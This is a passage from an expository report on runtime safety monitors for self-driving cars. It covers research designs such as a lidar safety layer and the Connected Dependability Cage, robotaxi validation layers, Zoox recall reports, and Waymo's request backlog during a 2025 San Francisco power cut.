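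A person lying on the road might be only 0.3 metres high, which by the same rule reduces the guaranteed range to 9 metres and the safe speed to 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). Fog and haze shorten the range of the lidar itself. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues suggest reducing the speed limit to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog.

The response depends on the fault:

- If the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the safety layer applies the emergency brake.
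- If the missed obstacle poses no danger, the safety layer only informs the mission layer, which can then examine that area more closely.
- If the air is too thick for the lidar to work reliably even at low speed, but no obstacle has gone undetected, the safety layer tells the mission layer to find a safe place to stop.

Bansal and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator, with Apollo as the mission layer and a stationary vehicle in the car's path. They combined eight starting speeds with ten distances and ran each combination ten times. In one configuration, they artificially triggered the fault response, so that the car braked as soon as the safety layer detected the obstacle. At starting speeds up to 17.7 m/s, the results matched those of a car that began an emergency stop at the start of the run, the best that braking alone can achieve. Above that speed, the car sometimes stopped in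 time, but the guarantee no longer applied.

These results support the calculated speed limit, but only for one kind of obstacle in one kind of situation. The assumed delay of 0.01 seconds was also optimistic, since obstacle detection and fault handling together took 0.048 seconds in the worst case. The longer delay lowers the safe speed only from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s. Both layers ran on the same computer, so the tests don't show how well the safety layer would survive a crash of the mission layer's software.

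The design also doesn't correct planning errors. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the mission layer fails to detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once the mission layer detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the mission layer then drives into the animal. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting a deer may be better than swerving into another car, and that the safety layer cannot compare the two. To catch planning errors, an engineer would have to add a check on the plan, such as whether it keeps a safe following distance.

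### The Connected Dependability Cage

Emergency braking is a crude response to a perception error if another part of the vehicle could still perceive the road. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib et al., 2026) proposes a vehicle that can rearrange its perception and keep driving.

Normally, several learned models detect objects independently, for example one with a camera and another with a lidar. A "function monitor" compares their results, but only within a safe zone around the car, whose size and shape depend on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about disagreements that don't matter, such as when only one model detects a distant car. If one model disagrees with the majority, the system leaves that model out and combines the others' results.

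An "anomaly monitor" uses autoencoders and similar networks to detect scenes unlike the training data. When it raises an alarm, the vehicle is supposed to switch entirely from the learned models to a simpler method that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If neither kind of perception is good enough, the vehicle makes an emergency stop or hands over to a remote control centre. Every alarm also starts a recording that engineers can use for retraining.

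Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car onto a box. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box came within the safe zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. Two models that disagree can't form a majority, so the test covers detecting a disagreement but not the vote.

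In another test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The training data contained no pedestrians in this posture, so the anomaly monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After retraining with the recorded images, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The design is meant to improve over time in this way, but the second test used the same kind of scene as the recording. Without an alarm, the ordinary planner is responsible for stopping the car, and the test did not examine whether it would.

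Aslam and colleagues describe these tests as qualitative. They tested each monitor separately, give no detection or false alarm rates, and have not yet validated the switch to the simpler perception method. In an unfamiliar scene that the learned models can handle, that switch would replace a correct list of objects with a cruder one.

Aslam and colleagues place the design in the context of two international standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software crash. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, including those in unknown scenarios. A detector that runs as programmed but misses a pedestrian falls under the second standard. They say that both standards assume detailed requirements, and that nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a pedestrian looks like in every posture and light. This is their main argument for checking learned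 perception while the vehicle is driving as well as before it is sold.

### What robotaxi operators say they use

Two robotaxi companies now describe a separate check on planned trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) mentions an onboard validation layer that verifies trajectories from the company's generative driving model. In an August 2026 blog post, Waymo (2026) calls this layer independent and AI-based, and says that it monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes.

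In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argues that even the best AI models still hallucinate. He also warns against relying on a single end-to-end model. Some of Waymo's competitors increasingly do so, which gives the company a commercial interest in the argument. Waymo uses a validation layer to check the driving system's plans. Like any such check, it can catch a missed pedestrian only if it doesn't rely on the driving system's own list of objects.

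The Next Web reports that Zoox has a separate collision checker, with its own perception, that can veto the main system's planned trajectory. Similarly, Mobileye separates its camera channel from its radar-lidar channel, and NVIDIA runs conventional software alongside an end-to-end model.

These are all the companies' descriptions of their designs. To judge how well the monitors work, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous trajectories they stop, how many they let through and how often they intervene needlessly.

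Zoox has also published how it decides whether its vehicles are safe enough. According to CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), the company estimates the risk of the whole system, including its operations, and compares it with targets. Its benchmark for human drivers is based partly on how risk varies with road speed. Zoox acknowledges that measuring the severity and likelihood of crashes is not enough for rare situations where a vehicle must avoid a collision. The Next Web reports that Zoox therefore keeps a set of such situations in which its robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human, but that the company does not disclose its fleet's current risk figure.

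Recall reports are better evidence of what goes wrong, because manufacturers have to submit them to NHTSA, although they write the reports themselves. Three reports from Zoox describe weaknesses that are relevant to monitors:

- **Misplaced confidence.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* concerns cars that creep out of driveways. Above 40 mph (64 km/h), the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other car would do and be unable to avoid a collision. A monitor based on the predictor's own confidence would have raised no alarm.
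- **A person next to the vehicle.** According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a stationary or very slow vehicle could lose track of someone lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox pointed out that a separate, parallel system detects impacts and notifies its remote staff. This helps if the vehicle has hit the person, but not if the person fell without touching it.
- **Smoke.** NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at the scene of an emergency. Smoke can affect cameras and lidar at the same time, so a second perception system may not help.

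Recalls show that vehicles on the road still had a weakness. They can't be used to calculate a monitor's detection rate, because nobody has to report the failures it prevented.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that many Waymo cars blocked streets. Some stopped before a junction with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of one, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

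According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it proceeds. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and Waymo acknowledges that the delayed responses contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets. The company introduced the requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

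A backlog like this can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a car that sends a new request waits ten minutes for an answer. These figures are illustrative, because Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays. The backlog would have been hard to predict from the average number of requests on an ordinary day, because a power cut makes many cars ask for help for the same reason at the same time.

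The harm from a needless request therefore varies. On a quiet day, it may delay one car by a few seconds. During the outage, every request also lengthened the wait for all the cars behind it in the queue, and a waiting car could block a junction. Under the cost formula, the cars should have needed a higher risk before asking, but the unusual conditions made them ask more often.

Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and told its cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to their depots in groups. It has since begun to give all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should prevent another backlog by reducing the number of requests to staff, but it also means that staff check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether this makes the cars less safe depends on how often staff used to overrule them,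 which Waymo has not said.
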